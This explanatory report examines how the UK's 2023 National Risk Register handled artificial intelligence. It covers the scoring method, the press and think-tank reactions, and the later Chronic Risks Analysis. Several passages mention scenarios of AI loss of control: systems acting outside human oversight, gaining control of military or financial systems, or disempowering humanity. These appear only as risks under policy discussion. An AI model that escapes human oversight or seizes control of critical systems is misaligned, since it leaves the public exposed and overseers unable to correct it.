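# Artificial intelligence in the UK National Risk Register 2023

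## What is the National Risk Register, and how did AI come to be in the 2023 edition?

The National Risk Register (NRR) is the British government's public assessment of the most serious emergencies the United Kingdom could face, from floods and pandemics to terrorist attacks. The Cabinet Office, the government's central department, produces it. The first edition came out in 2008 to fulfil a commitment in the National Security Strategy, and HM Government's *National Risk Register (NRR) of Civil Emergencies* (2013) lists five more up to 2017. A seventh followed in 2020 and an eighth on 3 August 2023. The eighth edition covers 89 risks and also has three pages on slower-moving "chronic" risks. Artificial intelligence (AI) has a short passage in those three pages but is not one of the 89 risks.

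The register is based on a classified document, the National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA), which departments and local emergency planners use. Earlier public versions were heavily condensed. HM Government's *National Risk Register* (2023) was the first to have the same structure, content and method as the NSRA, with only a small number of details withheld for security or commercial reasons. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a British think tank, counted 89 risks in the 2023 edition, up from 38 in 2020, in its *Response to the National Risk Register 2023* (2023). Because the two documents now matched more closely, whatever officials left out of the classified assessment was also missing from the public one.

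The 2023 edition is intended for people who plan for emergencies, including voluntary groups, businesses (especially those that run critical infrastructure) and academics who can challenge the assessments. The government says explicitly that it is not for the general public. Much of the planning happens locally, in bodies such as England's 38 Local Resilience Forums, which bring together the emergency services and other responders and write registers for their own areas. Officials choose a representative range of bad events so that planners can prepare for the consequences that many of them share, such as mass casualties or the loss of essential services. Planners can do this without a forecast of which event will happen.

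### How the government scores a risk

Each risk has an owner, usually a department, which starts by writing a "reasonable worst-case scenario". This is the worst plausible form of the risk, excluding highly unlikely variations. The scores that follow apply to that scenario, not to the hazard in general.

Next the owner estimates the likelihood that the scenario will happen at least once within two years for malicious risks, or within five years for all others. Estimates for floods or accidents are based on data, modelling and expert analysis. For attacks, assessors combine their judgements of the attackers' intent, the attackers' capability and the targets' vulnerability into a single percentage.

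Assessors score a scenario's impact from 0 to 5 on each of seven dimensions: human welfare, public behaviour, essential services, the economy, the environment, security and international relations. They then combine these into one overall score. The likelihood bands and the example thresholds for deaths and cost are as follows.

| Score | Likelihood within the period | Deaths | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|
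| 1 | under 0.2% | 1–8 | millions of pounds |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 9–40 | tens of millions |
| 3 | 1–5% | 41–200 | hundreds of millions |
| 4 | 5–25% | 201–1,000 | billions |
| 5 | over 25% | over 1,000 | tens of billions |

Outside experts and specialists from within government then challenge the numbers, and officials attach a confidence rating and plot the result on a matrix.

Cyber attacks on infrastructure are number 11 on the 2023 matrix, with an impact of 3 and a likelihood of 4. Because the risk is malicious, the likelihood score means a chance of between 5% and 25% that the scenario occurs at least once in two years. An impact of 3 is "moderate", which corresponds to 41 to 200 deaths or a cost in the hundreds of millions. Those figures are illustrative, and an attack that killed nobody could still reach a 3 by damaging services. The point on the matrix is also an average, because officials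 grouped the most sensitive risks before plotting them. The register has separate entries for cyber attacks on gas, electricity, fuel and civil nuclear systems, among others, but a reader cannot tell from the 3 whether one of these attacks would be far worse than the rest.

The scale is also capped, so an event that killed 1,100 people and one that killed a million would both score 5 for deaths. Sam Hilton, a research affiliate at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, told a parliamentary inquiry in February 2021 that capped scales and reasonable worst cases together play down high-impact risks (*Written evidence submitted by Sam Hilton*). His main example was pandemic influenza. Planners had considered a bird flu that killed 60% of those infected, judged it almost impossible to prepare for, and used the milder Spanish flu of 1918 as their model. Their "worst case" therefore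 depended partly on what it was reasonable to plan for, not only on what could happen. Both limits would also affect a catastrophic AI scenario assessed with this method.

### Why the chronic risks came out

All 89 entries are acute risks, which are discrete events that may need an emergency response, such as a wildfire or a biological attack. Chronic risks are continuous challenges that erode the economy, the community, the way of life or national security. They usually unfold over a longer time, and governments respond to them mainly by changing policy. The two kinds interact. For example, antimicrobial resistance, a chronic risk, could make a pandemic deadlier because more patients would die of bacterial infections that antibiotics no longer cured.

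Earlier assessments mixed acute and chronic risks. The matrix in HM Government's *National Risk Register* (2020) includes antimicrobial resistance and three forms of serious and organised crime alongside storms and earthquakes. Officials removed the chronic risks from the 2022 NSRA, and the 2023 register also left them out. The government said that people who respond to emergencies would find a list of emergencies easier to use.

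The Royal Academy of Engineering makes a fuller case for the change. The Cabinet Office asked it in January 2021 to review the method behind the 2019 NSRA. It published its report, *Building resilience* (Royal Academy of Engineering, 2023), in April 2023, by which time the government had already adopted many of the proposals. The second of the report's 13 recommendations is that the NSRA should focus on acute risks and that a "separate but linked process" should deal with chronic ones. The University of Sheffield's *Cabinet Office publishes National Risk Register* (2023) attributes the change to this recommendation. Joan Cordiner, who led the review, is a professor at the university.

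The Academy's main reason follows from the scoring method. A reasonable worst-case scenario describes a single event, but money laundering and antimicrobial resistance are ongoing. It makes little sense to ask how likely they are to happen "at least once" when they are already happening. The reviewers also heard that chronic risks confused local planners, and that such different risks were too unlike each other to score on one scale.

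This is a good argument for creating a second process for chronic risks, but a much weaker one for simply removing them from the first. By August 2023 the government had removed them and promised a separate process, but it did not publish the resulting *Chronic Risks Analysis* until July 2025.

### What the Lords committee heard about AI

While the Academy was working, the House of Lords Select Committee on Risk Assessment and Risk Planning examined the same system and found nearly the opposite fault. The committee took evidence from 85 witnesses and saw a restricted version of the NSRA. Its report, *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021), criticised the assessment for taking too little account of chronic and long-term risks, for a bias against unlikely but very damaging events, and for far too much secrecy. The government later listed the inquiry among the influences on its own review of the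 NSRA, and it became much more open, increasing the number of published risks to 89. The later creation of a separate process for chronic risks made it possible to satisfy both the committee and the Academy on that issue.

AI was one of the committee's case studies. Stephen Cave, director of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge, gave evidence on 13 January 2021, published in the committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2021). Cave said that the existing assessment covered digital technology through two narrow topics, cyber attacks and disinformation, and that adding AI as a third would not help because AI was a general technology, closer to steam or electricity. Cave argued that a committee on the risks of the steam engine 200 years earlier might have worried about exploding boilers and missed the industrialisation of warfare and the growth of a new working class.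 Cave called looking for discrete AI risks to chart beside flooding "the wrong approach", and wanted officials to start from outcomes they wished to avoid, such as civil unrest or the collapse of critical infrastructure, and ask how AI made each more likely.

Simon Beard of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk also complained that the NSRA covered only the immediate future, treated every risk as an outside event, and focused heavily on attacks, with very little on systemic risks. John Thornhill, innovation editor of the *Financial Times*, had been experimenting with GPT-3, a text generator from the American company OpenAI, and expected such systems to amplify disinformation.

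Cave argued against giving AI an entry of its own, but wanted it considered throughout the assessment. The government's next step, a separate list of chronic risks, does not do that by itself, so Cave's testimony is weaker support for it than it may appear. The peers did not press Cave's point in the summary of their report, which has no finding on AI by name, only a general warning that advances in technology had raised the threat from malicious use.

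### How AI entered the register

The register briefly mentioned AI before 2023. An older edition, published when the NSRA and the National Risk Assessment were still separate documents, covered only emergency events and excluded "longer-term trends such as technological advances or climate change". By 2017, the Cabinet Office's *National Risk Register of Civil Emergencies* had a page on long-term trends, separate from the assessed risks. The 2020 edition has a similar section, in which HM Government wrote that advances such as AI and quantum technologies would change how the economy functions and how people work, that much of this might be beneficial, and that everyone should stay aware of it. The section begins with a statement that the register does not assess the likelihood or impact of these trends. The 2020 entries on cyber attacks and disinformation, where readers might expect AI to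 appear as a danger, do not mention it.

The much fuller treatment of AI in the 2023 edition grew out of several months of policymaking. In March 2023 the government published the Integrated Review Refresh, an update of its foreign and security strategy, in which it promised a new process for chronic risks. According to CLTR, this process was to include a cross-government exercise to identify vulnerabilities. The Refresh also described AI as an area of British strategic advantage that created some vulnerability. In a white paper on AI the same month, the government committed to a central function to identify and monitor AI risks. Ministers also set up the Foundation Model Taskforce, named after the large general-purpose models behind systems such as ChatGPT, and announced that Britain would host the first global summit on AI safety. The government cited all four in the register's passage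 on AI.

These references help to date the passage. Officials finalised the underlying NSRA in autumn 2022, and the white paper came out the following March, so the AI passage as published cannot have come from the assessment. The most likely explanation is that officials wrote it for the public document in the spring or summer of 2023, when AI had become a priority for ministers, though this is an inference. If so, it is not based on an unpublished risk score. The government had also removed chronic risks from the NSRA by then, which supports this explanation. However, the NSRA remains classified, and one of its acute scenarios may mention AI.

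In the 2023 edition, the government described climate change, antimicrobial resistance, serious and organised crime and AI as examples of chronic risks "previously found in the NRR". Antimicrobial resistance and organised crime had scores in the 2020 edition, but climate change and AI appeared there only as background trends. Press reports that treated 2023 as AI's first appearance in the register were therefore mistaken. *Climate change dropped from government risk register* (Owen, 2023), published by Civil Service World, was mistaken in a different way. It reported that AI was among the risks the government had "dropped", although the 2020 edition had no AI entry. In 2020, AI shared one sentence with quantum technologies. In 2023, it had a passage under its own heading, and Oliver Dowden, then deputy prime minister, mentioned it in the *Foreword* (2023). The government did not give AI a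 score in either edition.

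## What does the 2023 register say about AI, and what does it leave out?

The 2023 register is more than 190 pages long and contains about 260 words on AI. They appear in one sentence in the foreword, two sentences on page 17 and a box on page 19.

In the foreword, Dowden mentions the war in Ukraine, COVID-19 and climate change before turning to AI. His sentence on AI refers to both "opportunities" and "a number of risks" but gives no example of either.

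The register's main discussion of AI is on page 17, where HM Government wrote that AI was another risk it was examining, with "implications spanning chronic and acute risks". For example, AI could increase harmful misinformation and disinformation (falsehoods spread by mistake and on purpose) or, "if handled improperly", reduce economic competitiveness. The government linked AI to no other specific harms in the document.

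The box on page 19 is the longest passage on AI, at about 200 words, but it describes no specific harm. It opens with opportunities, such as faster progress in pharmaceuticals, then mentions "a range of potential risks" and "uncertainty about its transformative impact". The rest mostly lists government activity, including the coming summit on AI safety, the National AI Strategy of 2021 and the central risk function promised in the white paper. Officials end by saying that addressing the risks would leave Britain better placed to use AI's advantages. The boxes on the other chronic risks are more concrete. Antimicrobial resistance kills an estimated 7,600 people a year in the UK, organised crime costs at least £37 billion a year, and the average UK surface temperature has risen by 1.2°C. Comparable figures for AI may not have existed in 2023, but officials could have described a harm without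 quantifying it, as they did two pages earlier.

The example about competitiveness is also ambiguous. "Handled improperly" could mean regulating AI too heavily, adopting it too slowly, or allowing a scandal that destroys public trust. On the first two readings, the danger is that Britain ends up with too little AI, which seems out of place in a register of emergencies.

The text on page 17 treats AI as both a chronic and an acute risk, but the layout presents it only as chronic, because the AI box is one of four that officials introduced as examples of chronic risks. On the same page, the government promised a new assessment process for chronic risks. The acute side of AI had no obvious place in that process and no entry among the register's 89 risks. Only the central risk function might have covered it.

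### How a chronic risk makes emergencies worse

The register covers acute risks, but the government also discusses chronic risks in it because they can make emergencies more likely or more serious. Its two examples are climate change and antimicrobial resistance. Climate change mainly affects likelihood, since it brings more of the severe weather that causes floods and wildfires, and it would move a flood to the right on the register's matrix. Antimicrobial resistance would move a pandemic up the matrix because it mainly affects impact, making a pandemic deadlier but not necessarily more likely.

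This only helps planners if it appears in the entries they plan from. Officials mention a changing or warming climate in the entries on wildfires, storms, heatwaves, drought and all three kinds of flooding. They don't mention antimicrobial resistance in the pandemic entry, even though they use that example on page 17. For AI, they never named an emergency that it would make worse, either in the entries or on page 17.

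The government stated that AI has implications for acute risks but gave no clear example. Disinformation could inflame a riot, undermine health advice during a pandemic or disrupt an election, and the register has entries that cover all three. But the word "disinformation" appears only on page 17, and the 2023 edition has no equivalent of the separate entry on disinformation in the 2020 edition. Lost competitiveness is even further from anything the emergency services would respond to.

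### Where AI does not appear

The term "artificial intelligence" or its abbreviation appears only on pages 4, 17 and 19 of the register. Neither appears in any of the risk summaries, even those where a reader would look first.

The cyber entries cover attacks on energy, health care, transport, telecommunications and finance. The telecommunications entry comes closest to mentioning AI, in a remark that attackers, including states, are seeking an edge through "advanced technological capabilities". The AI passages do not mention cyber attacks. Officials had become more worried about cyber attacks in general. ITPro's *Threat of cyber attacks to national security* (2023) reported that they had classed such attacks as "minor" in 2020 and "moderate" in 2023. They did not cite AI as a reason for the change.

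In the entry on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, the government describes reducing the danger by detecting hazardous materials and limiting access to them and their precursors. The entry does not discuss the possibility that an AI system could help someone make a weapon. Such help would reduce the need for expertise, which these measures do not address, and so make attackers more capable and an attack more likely.

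The three state-threat entries cover attacks on financial infrastructure, a retail bank and transatlantic cables, again without mentioning AI. The public disorder entry lists long-standing grievances and single incidents as the causes of unrest, but not online falsehoods. The entries on technological failure in banking describe IT faults but not automated decisions that go wrong.

Five subjects are therefore missing from the AI passages:

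- loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside human oversight and people cannot readily stop or correct it
- help for people who want to make biological or chemical weapons
- AI-assisted cyber attacks
- accidents caused by AI in critical systems such as power or finance
- catastrophe of any kind, although "catastrophic" is the register's ordinary label for an impact of 5

The register also has none of the analysis for AI that it has for the risks it assesses. For example, it has two pages on *Xylella fastidiosa*, a bacterium that kills plants and has the lowest impact score in the register. Officials described a scenario (an outbreak in an area with three to five plant nurseries) and estimated the cost at over £7.5 million to five nurseries and £5 million to the government over five years. They also considered a worse variation, listed what a response would need, such as surveillance,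 diagnosis and the disposal of infected plants, discussed how long businesses would take to recover, and placed the risk on the matrix for likelihood and impact.

The government's partial defence is that it prepares for consequences that many risks share. A hospital without electricity needs generators whether a storm or a faulty algorithm caused the power cut. This defence works for many AI accidents, but less well where the cause changes the response. According to the register, for example, recovery from a cyber attack on the electricity system could take longer than expected, depending on how sophisticated the attack was. Recovery would be harder still if an AI system were still acting while engineers tried to repair the damage.

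### What the government said elsewhere about frontier AI

The government already knew about all the missing subjects. On 24 July 2023, ten days before the register came out, the House of Lords debated advanced AI. According to Hansard (2023), the official record, Lord Ravensdale opened with the economist Martin Weitzman's argument about climate change, that a small chance of a terrible outcome can justify spending a lot of money now, and applied it to superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities in every area. Fairfax of Cameron (2023), in *Advanced Artificial Intelligence Debate*, spent most of a five-minute speech on human extinction and cited a public statement by AI researchers and company leaders that reducing this risk should be a global priority. Baroness Stowell, who chaired the Lords committee on communications and digital matters, disagreed with this emphasis and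 warned against letting "scaremongering about the future" distract from present risks and opportunities.

The minister for AI, Viscount Camrose (2023), replied for the government that "the possibility of super-intelligence putting humanity in danger" was a risk that might be difficult to quantify, and that such risks needed careful consideration and, "where appropriate", action. He told peers that the white paper's central functions would allow the government to identify, monitor and respond to AI risks, "including existential risks" and biosecurity risks. In the register, officials described the same work as identifying and monitoring "the risks that come from AI", without mentioning existential or biosecurity risks.

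This is the clearest contrast between the register and what ministers were saying at the time, though its significance is limited. Camrose was answering peers' points, and he called the warnings of AI pioneers stark, "however uncertain they may be". Promising to monitor a risk is also much less than assessing it. Still, the reply makes it hard to argue that the government left existential risk out of the register because it considered the subject outside its responsibilities.

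By October the government was saying much more about AI risks. Before the summit, it published a set of papers on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the time. In the UK government's press release *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously* (2023), Rishi Sunak said that doing the right thing meant "being honest with people about the risks from these technologies". One paper covered the security risks of generative AI up to 2025 and drew partly on intelligence assessments. The main paper, the UK government's *Frontier AI* (2023), covered three kinds of danger: misuse, harm to society, and loss of control. Of these, the register's AI passages touch only on harm to society, in the remark about misinformation and disinformation.

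A post on the forum LessWrong, *UK Government publishes “Frontier AI”* (2023), reproduces the paper's main passages on loss of control. According to these passages, many experts consider it a real possibility, and it could be "permanent and catastrophic". In the paper's account, developers would first have to build highly capable AI agents, which some experts doubt is possible. Those agents might then outperform human experts in fields such as political strategy, weapons design or self-improvement. They would also need to be given, or to gain, control over systems with large effects, such as military or financial ones. The paper calls the catastrophic version "a hypothetical and hotly disputed risk".

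This paper came out almost three months after the register, and the UK government said in its opening lines that it did not represent official policy or the views of the experts who had reviewed it. It would therefore be unfair to treat it as a risk assessment that officials had kept out of the register. It is more awkward that the research behind it was already under way when the register came out. The Government Office for Science, or GO-Science, gathered evidence from more than 50 experts and from published research between April and September 2023 for an annex on the future risks of frontier AI, including the "dangerous capabilities" of such systems. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023 roundtable chairs' summaries* (2023) record that the summit, which officials had offered in the AI box as their response to AI's risks, included a session on loss of control.

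The gap is most likely due to the difference in document type. A discussion paper can describe a disputed risk without resolving it, but an entry in the register needs a scenario, an owner and two scores, and the classified assessment that would have supplied them was finished in autumn 2022. That would explain why AI has no entry, but not why a box without scores could not have included one sentence on loss of control or weapons.

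### Where would an AI catastrophe fall on the matrix?

The government has not published an answer to this question. What follows is reasoning from its published method, with invented numbers for AI.

The pandemic entry shows what happens at the top of the impact scale. Officials assumed that half the population would fall ill, that 4% of those people would need hospital care and that 2.5% would die. Half of roughly 67 million people is 33.5 million, which gives about 1.34 million hospital patients and up to 840,000 deaths. On the scale for deaths this scores 5, and so would an event that killed 1,001 people, though the pandemic is over 800 times deadlier. (Deaths are only one indicator, so the smaller event would need to do serious damage in other ways to reach an overall 5.)

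Below the ceiling, each step on the scale represents about five times as many deaths as the one before. If officials had extended the scale at the same rate, the bands would be as follows.

| Hypothetical score | Deaths |
|---|---|
| 5 | 1,001–5,000 |
| 6 | 5,001–25,000 |
| 7 | 25,001–125,000 |
| 8 | 125,001–625,000 |
| 9 | 625,001–3.1 million |
| 10 | 3.1–15.6 million |
| 11 | 15.6–78 million |

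The pandemic would score 9 and an event that killed everyone in the UK would score 11, but on the real scale both score 5. A minister deciding how much to spend on prevention needs to tell them apart, though a planner preparing hospitals and mortuaries may not, since either would overwhelm the system.

The likelihood score can depend on whether the catastrophe is accidental or deliberate. Suppose an AI catastrophe had a 1% chance of happening over 20 years, spread evenly. If it began as an accident, assessors would use the five-year window, where the chance is about 0.25% and the score is 2. If someone caused it deliberately, they would use the two-year window, where the chance is about 0.1% and the score is 1. Assuming an even spread also favours a higher score. Fairfax of Cameron told the Lords that the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio thought AI might become able to disempower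 humanity within five to 20 years. On that view, almost all of the danger in 2023 lay beyond both windows, so the score would have been 1 in either case. The catastrophe would then share a square with an accident at a British nuclear power station, which also has an impact of 5 and a likelihood below 0.2%.

An extreme AI scenario might never be scored, because officials first discard highly unlikely variations. The entry on the accidental release of a pathogen from a laboratory is a useful parallel, since the worst accident with that technology could also spread worldwide. Officials assumed that the outbreak would stay local, that responders would identify it quickly and that antiviral drugs would work, so they gave it an impact score of 2. An AI entry written in the same way might describe a failure that engineers contained within days, and readers would learn nothing about the extreme case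 from its low score.

Assessors also focus on harm within the UK, even when an event happens abroad. A limited nuclear war between two other countries, with famine and mass casualties in the region, has an impact score of 4, one below the pandemic's. A worldwide AI catastrophe would presumably reach 5 through its effects in Britain alone, but deaths elsewhere would add little to the score.

Officials go beyond the reasonable worst case in the scenarios for nuclear accidents and for a physical attack on a civil nuclear site. For sites in Britain, the government explains that the law requires such planning. HM Government also states in a footnote that a scenario for a nuclear attack on the UK exists "at a higher classification". The method can therefore accommodate extreme events when there is a legal duty or a strong enough reason. A missing entry does not prove that nobody in government has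 written a scenario, though there is no such footnote for AI.

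## How did commentators react, and do their criticisms hold?

Journalists disagreed about whether the government had added AI to the register or removed it. Tech Monitor (2023) reported on the day of publication that AI appeared in the register for the first time, and OODA Loop, a technology news site, wrote that Britain had officially classed it as a security threat. A day later, Owen reported in Civil Service World that AI was among the chronic risks the government had dropped.

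Both versions have some basis in the text. Officials gave AI its own heading under "Chronic risks", so the government did label it a chronic risk. But they also wrote that chronic risks "are not included in the NRR", so a reader could easily conclude, as Owen did, that the government had removed AI. Neither version is quite right, because both editions mention AI without assessing it.

Some outlets read more into the passage than it contains. AlterNet put the rise of AI "among the gravest" threats in the register, beside nuclear miscalculation. The register gives nuclear miscalculation an impact score of 4 and a likelihood of 5–25%, but it does not score AI, so AI cannot be ranked. Hackread's *AI Flagged as “Chronic Risk” in UK Government’s Risk Register 2023 Report* presented the general definition of a chronic risk as a finding about AI. The most accurate account was probably Global Government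 Forum's *UK government risk register sets out 89 serious threats to national security* (2023), which described the 89 risks separately from four chronic risks that the government had "highlighted".

Ministers did not present the register as news about AI. Dowden launched it at a port handling wind turbines, and the launch material carried by Security World Market highlights energy supplies, drones and undersea cables. It mentions AI only in a comment from James Ginns of CLTR, who looked forward to helping the government assess chronic risks, "especially in AI and biosecurity".

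### "Barely mentioned"

Tech Monitor reported that Darren Jones, a Labour MP who would later present the 2026 register as a minister, complained on the day of publication that AI was "barely mentioned" and that ministers "don't know what to do" about it. The first complaint is correct, but the second goes too far, because the government had already set up a taskforce and planned a summit and a central risk function. A fairer criticism would have been that these were institutions and meetings, and that officials had not listed a measure against any particular harm.

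Jones wanted the prime minister to create an AI sub-committee of the National Security Council, where senior ministers discuss security policy. He also wanted the Hiroshima process, the G7's talks on AI, to work with technology companies on faster investment in safety technology. Later that month he proposed a "club of the most advanced AI nations" that would include China and the companies, according to UKTN's *China should be at UK's AI summit, says Labour's Darren Jones* (2023). He thought a new international regulator with enforcement powers was unlikely because the Americans would not let one give orders to their businesses.

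These proposals are about who should deal with AI, and ministers could have adopted all of them without changing the register. The sub-committee might still have helped indirectly, because the register's method depends on each risk having an owner, and AI involves so many departments that none is the obvious owner.

### The missing acute risks

CLTR made a more precise criticism. It welcomed the central risk function but objected that AI was "missing from the acute risks", although officials had acknowledged that AI posed both acute and chronic risks. CLTR said AI could exacerbate risks such as accidents, cyber attacks, and misinformation or disinformation.

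Accidents, cyber attacks and disinformation are existing dangers that AI might make worse, so the simplest remedy would have been to add a few sentences about AI to the existing entries, as officials had done for climate change. That would have been easy for accidents and cyber attacks, but disinformation would have needed a new entry because the 2023 edition no longer had one.

Under the government's method, a few sentences about AI are not enough if it changes a risk so much that the risk needs another scenario. Officials add a scenario if it would have "substantially different impacts or require significantly different planning", which is why flooding has three. If AI only makes fraudulent emails cheaper to produce, planners face the same attack more often, and a higher likelihood score covers it. An attack whose methods changed while engineers were responding might well need its own scenario.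 CLTR did not say which of its examples would meet this test.

It also asked for the register to name the department responsible for each risk and list what that department was doing about it. The 2020 edition had short sections on what the government was doing, but the 2023 entries mostly leave this out.

For chronic risks, CLTR wanted an assessment that included extreme risks and looked 15 to 25 years ahead. Looking 25 years ahead would cover the whole range of five to 20 years that Fairfax of Cameron had cited in the Lords for AI that could disempower humanity. CLTR exists to reduce extreme risks, so its request is unsurprising, but the gap is real because most of that range lies beyond the periods the register covers.

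CLTR set out its own approach to AI the same month, in a briefing with the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. Janjeva, Mulani and colleagues (2023), in *Strengthening Resilience to AI Risk*, called the UK "inadequately resilient" to AI risks and sorted those risks by the stage at which they arise:

- During design, training and testing, a model may acquire dangerous capabilities or goals its developers did not intend. In the briefing's invented example, a medical system meant to find cancer drugs picks ones that kill healthy cells too.
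- Once people use a system, it may cause accidents, such as a traffic-control system that fails at a busy junction in extreme weather. People may also misuse it, for instance by turning a drug-discovery model to the design of toxins.
- As AI spreads through society, it may displace workers, entrench discrimination, concentrate power or make reliable information harder to find.

The second group roughly matches the register's acute risks, and the third its chronic risks. The first does not fit naturally into either category, because nothing has yet happened to the public. But Janjeva and colleagues argue that policy works best where a risk first arises, which for a powerful general-purpose model is often before release.

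They therefore proposed that developers report to regulators on their models, assess the likely impact before release and monitor systems afterwards. Government would explore licensing, registration and legal liability. It would also draw "red lines" in critical infrastructure, so that humans, not autonomous AI agents, controlled functions such as the power supply and the nuclear deterrent. They also proposed collecting AI incidents systematically, which would have been the most useful proposal for the register's assessors, who estimate the likelihood of accidents partly from data. The briefing itself could not have supplied the scores, because its framework does not try to quantify or compare risks.

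### Time horizons and scenarios

Resilience specialists said much less about AI and more about the register's method. Robert Hall, who used to run the business network Resilience First, called it a "shame" in *UK risk register digest* (2023) that the government had not updated its coverage of AI and the other chronic risks. The Institute of Civil Protection and Emergency Management (ICPEM) does not mention AI in its review, *The United Kingdom's National Risk Register* (2023).

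Both commentators thought the register's time horizons were too short. ICPEM also complained that the register was poorly connected to the Government Office for Science's foresight programme. The case of AI supports this criticism, because that office was gathering evidence on frontier AI in the same months.

Hall wanted a horizon of at least ten years for every risk, arguing that a short one discourages discussion of emerging and very uncertain risks. That is true, but with the existing scale, planners would lose much of their ability to tell malicious risks apart. If the chance of an attack stays constant, a 5.6% chance over two years becomes 25% over ten, which is where the top likelihood band begins. Cyber attacks on infrastructure, now somewhere between 5% and 25%, would almost certainly move into the top band, along with most other malicious risks that now score 4. Officials could redraw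 the bands, but a second assessment with a longer horizon, as CLTR proposed, seems better.

Hall called the reasonable worst-case scenario subjective because somebody has to decide what is reasonable. ICPEM made a similar point and added that most scenarios run to only 100–200 words and treat risks one at a time, although emergencies often happen together. It concluded that the entries were difficult to turn into planning scenarios. A typical AI entry would have had the same weaknesses, so planners may have lost less by its absence than the length of the complaints suggests. Hall also suggested focusing more on generic consequences than on specific causes, which is an argument against giving AI an entry.

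### The government's defence

The government answered in the register, and again online in the Cabinet Office's *About the National Risk Register*, that emergency planners needed a list of emergencies and that chronic risks needed a separate process. In the meantime, it would deal with chronic risks through "ongoing policy and operational work".

This is a good reply to anyone who wanted the register to score AI's effect on competitiveness alongside risks such as storms, because local planners can do nothing about competitiveness. But it does not answer CLTR, whose complaint was about acute risks. HM Government had itself accepted that some AI risks were acute, so it needed another reason to leave them out.

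The underlying assessment dates from autumn 2022 and aimed to be representative, not exhaustive. These are better reasons, and both could justify the lack of a scored AI entry. They are less convincing as reasons why the existing entries don't mention AI, because the experts who reviewed the assessment were also supposed to identify long-term trends that put a risk in context. Officials could have included AI as one of these trends without giving it a score.

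In a policy paper on resilience, the UK government wrote that chronic risks, from climate change "through to artificial intelligence, can exacerbate acute risks". CLTR had made a similar point.

### Was there already too much attention to extreme risks?

Some critics thought the government was paying too much attention to AI catastrophe. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee made this case best in *Large language models and generative AI* (February 2024), published after an inquiry with 41 expert witnesses. The committee argued that the government had moved too far towards "a narrow view of AI safety". It wanted more attention to commercial opportunities and near-term risks, and warned that Britain might otherwise come to depend on foreign companies for a critical technology. It also called concerns about existential risk exaggerated.

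This complaint was about AI policy as a whole and hardly applies to the register. Officials began its box on AI with opportunities, and the one social harm they named, false information, was among the committee's own near-term concerns.

The committee also did some of the work that officials had not, using the register's impact scale to sketch reasonable worst cases for several uses of language models, the systems behind chatbots. It imagined cyber attacks with higher infection rates in critical public services or infrastructure, and disinformation that undermined confidence in a national election and left a long dispute over the result. One witness, Lyric Jain of the counter-disinformation company Logically, estimated that material comparable to Russia's 2016 American election campaign, which had cost at least $10 million, could now be produced for $1,000. The committee expected the near-term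 security risks to have "minor" to "moderate" impacts. Each sketch is only a sentence or so long, far short of a full assessment, but they show that AI fits the register's format well enough for a first attempt.

The committee defined catastrophic risk using the register's top impact band and judged that such events were not likely within three years, but that nobody could rule them out. It said AI could cause one by helping someone release a biological or chemical agent, by making cyber tools much more destructive, or through the sudden failure of a model connected to critical infrastructure. Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser, told the inquiry that the warning signs of a pandemic were well understood, but that nobody had set out equivalent signs for catastrophic AI risks.

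The committee's forecast does not justify leaving catastrophic risks out of a register with a horizon of two to five years. Nearly every risk in the register is "not likely", including a civil nuclear accident at under 0.2%. The committee's three-year forecast also ends in early 2027, while the register's five-year horizon runs to August 2028. The forecast therefore omits the last 18 months, and the committee expected models to become more capable over time. The committee itself called for an urgent assessment of the routes to catastrophe and asked the government to publish an AI risk register, preferably aligned with the NSRA.

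The case for leaving out existential risk is stronger. The committee found that systems able to pose it did not yet exist. It thought such risks were "almost certain" not to materialise within three years and "highly likely" not to within a decade. On the intelligence yardstick printed in the register, "highly likely" means 80–90%, which would leave a 10–20% chance of disaster within ten years. The committee can hardly have meant that, since it also called the chance "remote", which on the same yardstick means 5% at most. Still, if its judgement is roughly right, a five-year scenario would have been largely guesswork and of little use to a local planner.

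When the Lords debated the report in November 2024, the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Strasburger objected that only seven of its 259 paragraphs dealt with existential risk, and that the committee "hoped" concern about it would decline (Strasburger, 2024, *Large Language Models and Generative AI*). This was a little unfair, because he mentioned the committee's three-year forecast but not its ten-year one. The committee had also said that the government had a duty to monitor all eventualities. His main argument was that extinction allows no second chance, so even a very small probability justifies paying for protection, much as people insure their houses against fire. This is a strong reason for the government to assess the risk, over decades if necessary, but not for doing so in a five-year emergency register.

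## What came of the separate assessments that the register promised?

According to the 2023 register, the government would also deal with AI through a new process for chronic risks and through the central risk function that ministers had promised in the white paper. The chronic risks process led to the Chronic Risks Analysis, which is public, but its four pages on AI do not mention loss of control. The central risk function led to the AI Risk Register. Ministers say it covers loss of control, but the government does not appear to have published any of it.

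### The chronic-risk process

On 4 December 2023, four months after the register came out, Dowden told Parliament in his *Deputy Prime Minister annual Resilience Statement* that officials were developing "new analysis and a programme of action that we will publish next year". He also listed "malign AI use-cases" among the threats to the country, alongside the war in Ukraine, extreme weather and cyber attacks.

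The analysis did not appear in 2024, the year Labour replaced the Conservatives in government. By January 2025 officials had a list of 26 chronic risks, including AI, but the analysis behind it was still classified. The government published the analysis on 8 July 2025, 19 months after Dowden's statement and almost two years after the register.

It is less clear what happened to the "programme of action". The Chronic Risks Analysis lists mitigations for each risk, but describes them as examples that may not represent current policy. The most likely candidate is the Resilience Action Plan, which the government published alongside the analysis. But the Cabinet Office's progress report a year later, *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026), describes the plan's approach as "all hazards". The plan aims to make the country better at coping with emergencies in general and does not address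 each chronic risk separately.

The Cabinet Office and GO-Science wrote the analysis. They argued that chronic risks are too systemic and long-lasting for the register's scoring method. Instead, they gathered published evidence and asked academics and other departments to challenge it. They used existing government scenarios to explore how each risk might develop, or held workshops where no scenarios existed. They also mapped which chronic and acute risks were most likely to affect one another.

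The result is a few pages of description for each risk on the list except one, without scores or a ranking. Officials left out end-to-end encryption, which prevents anyone but the sender and recipient from reading a message, because they were still reviewing its implications.

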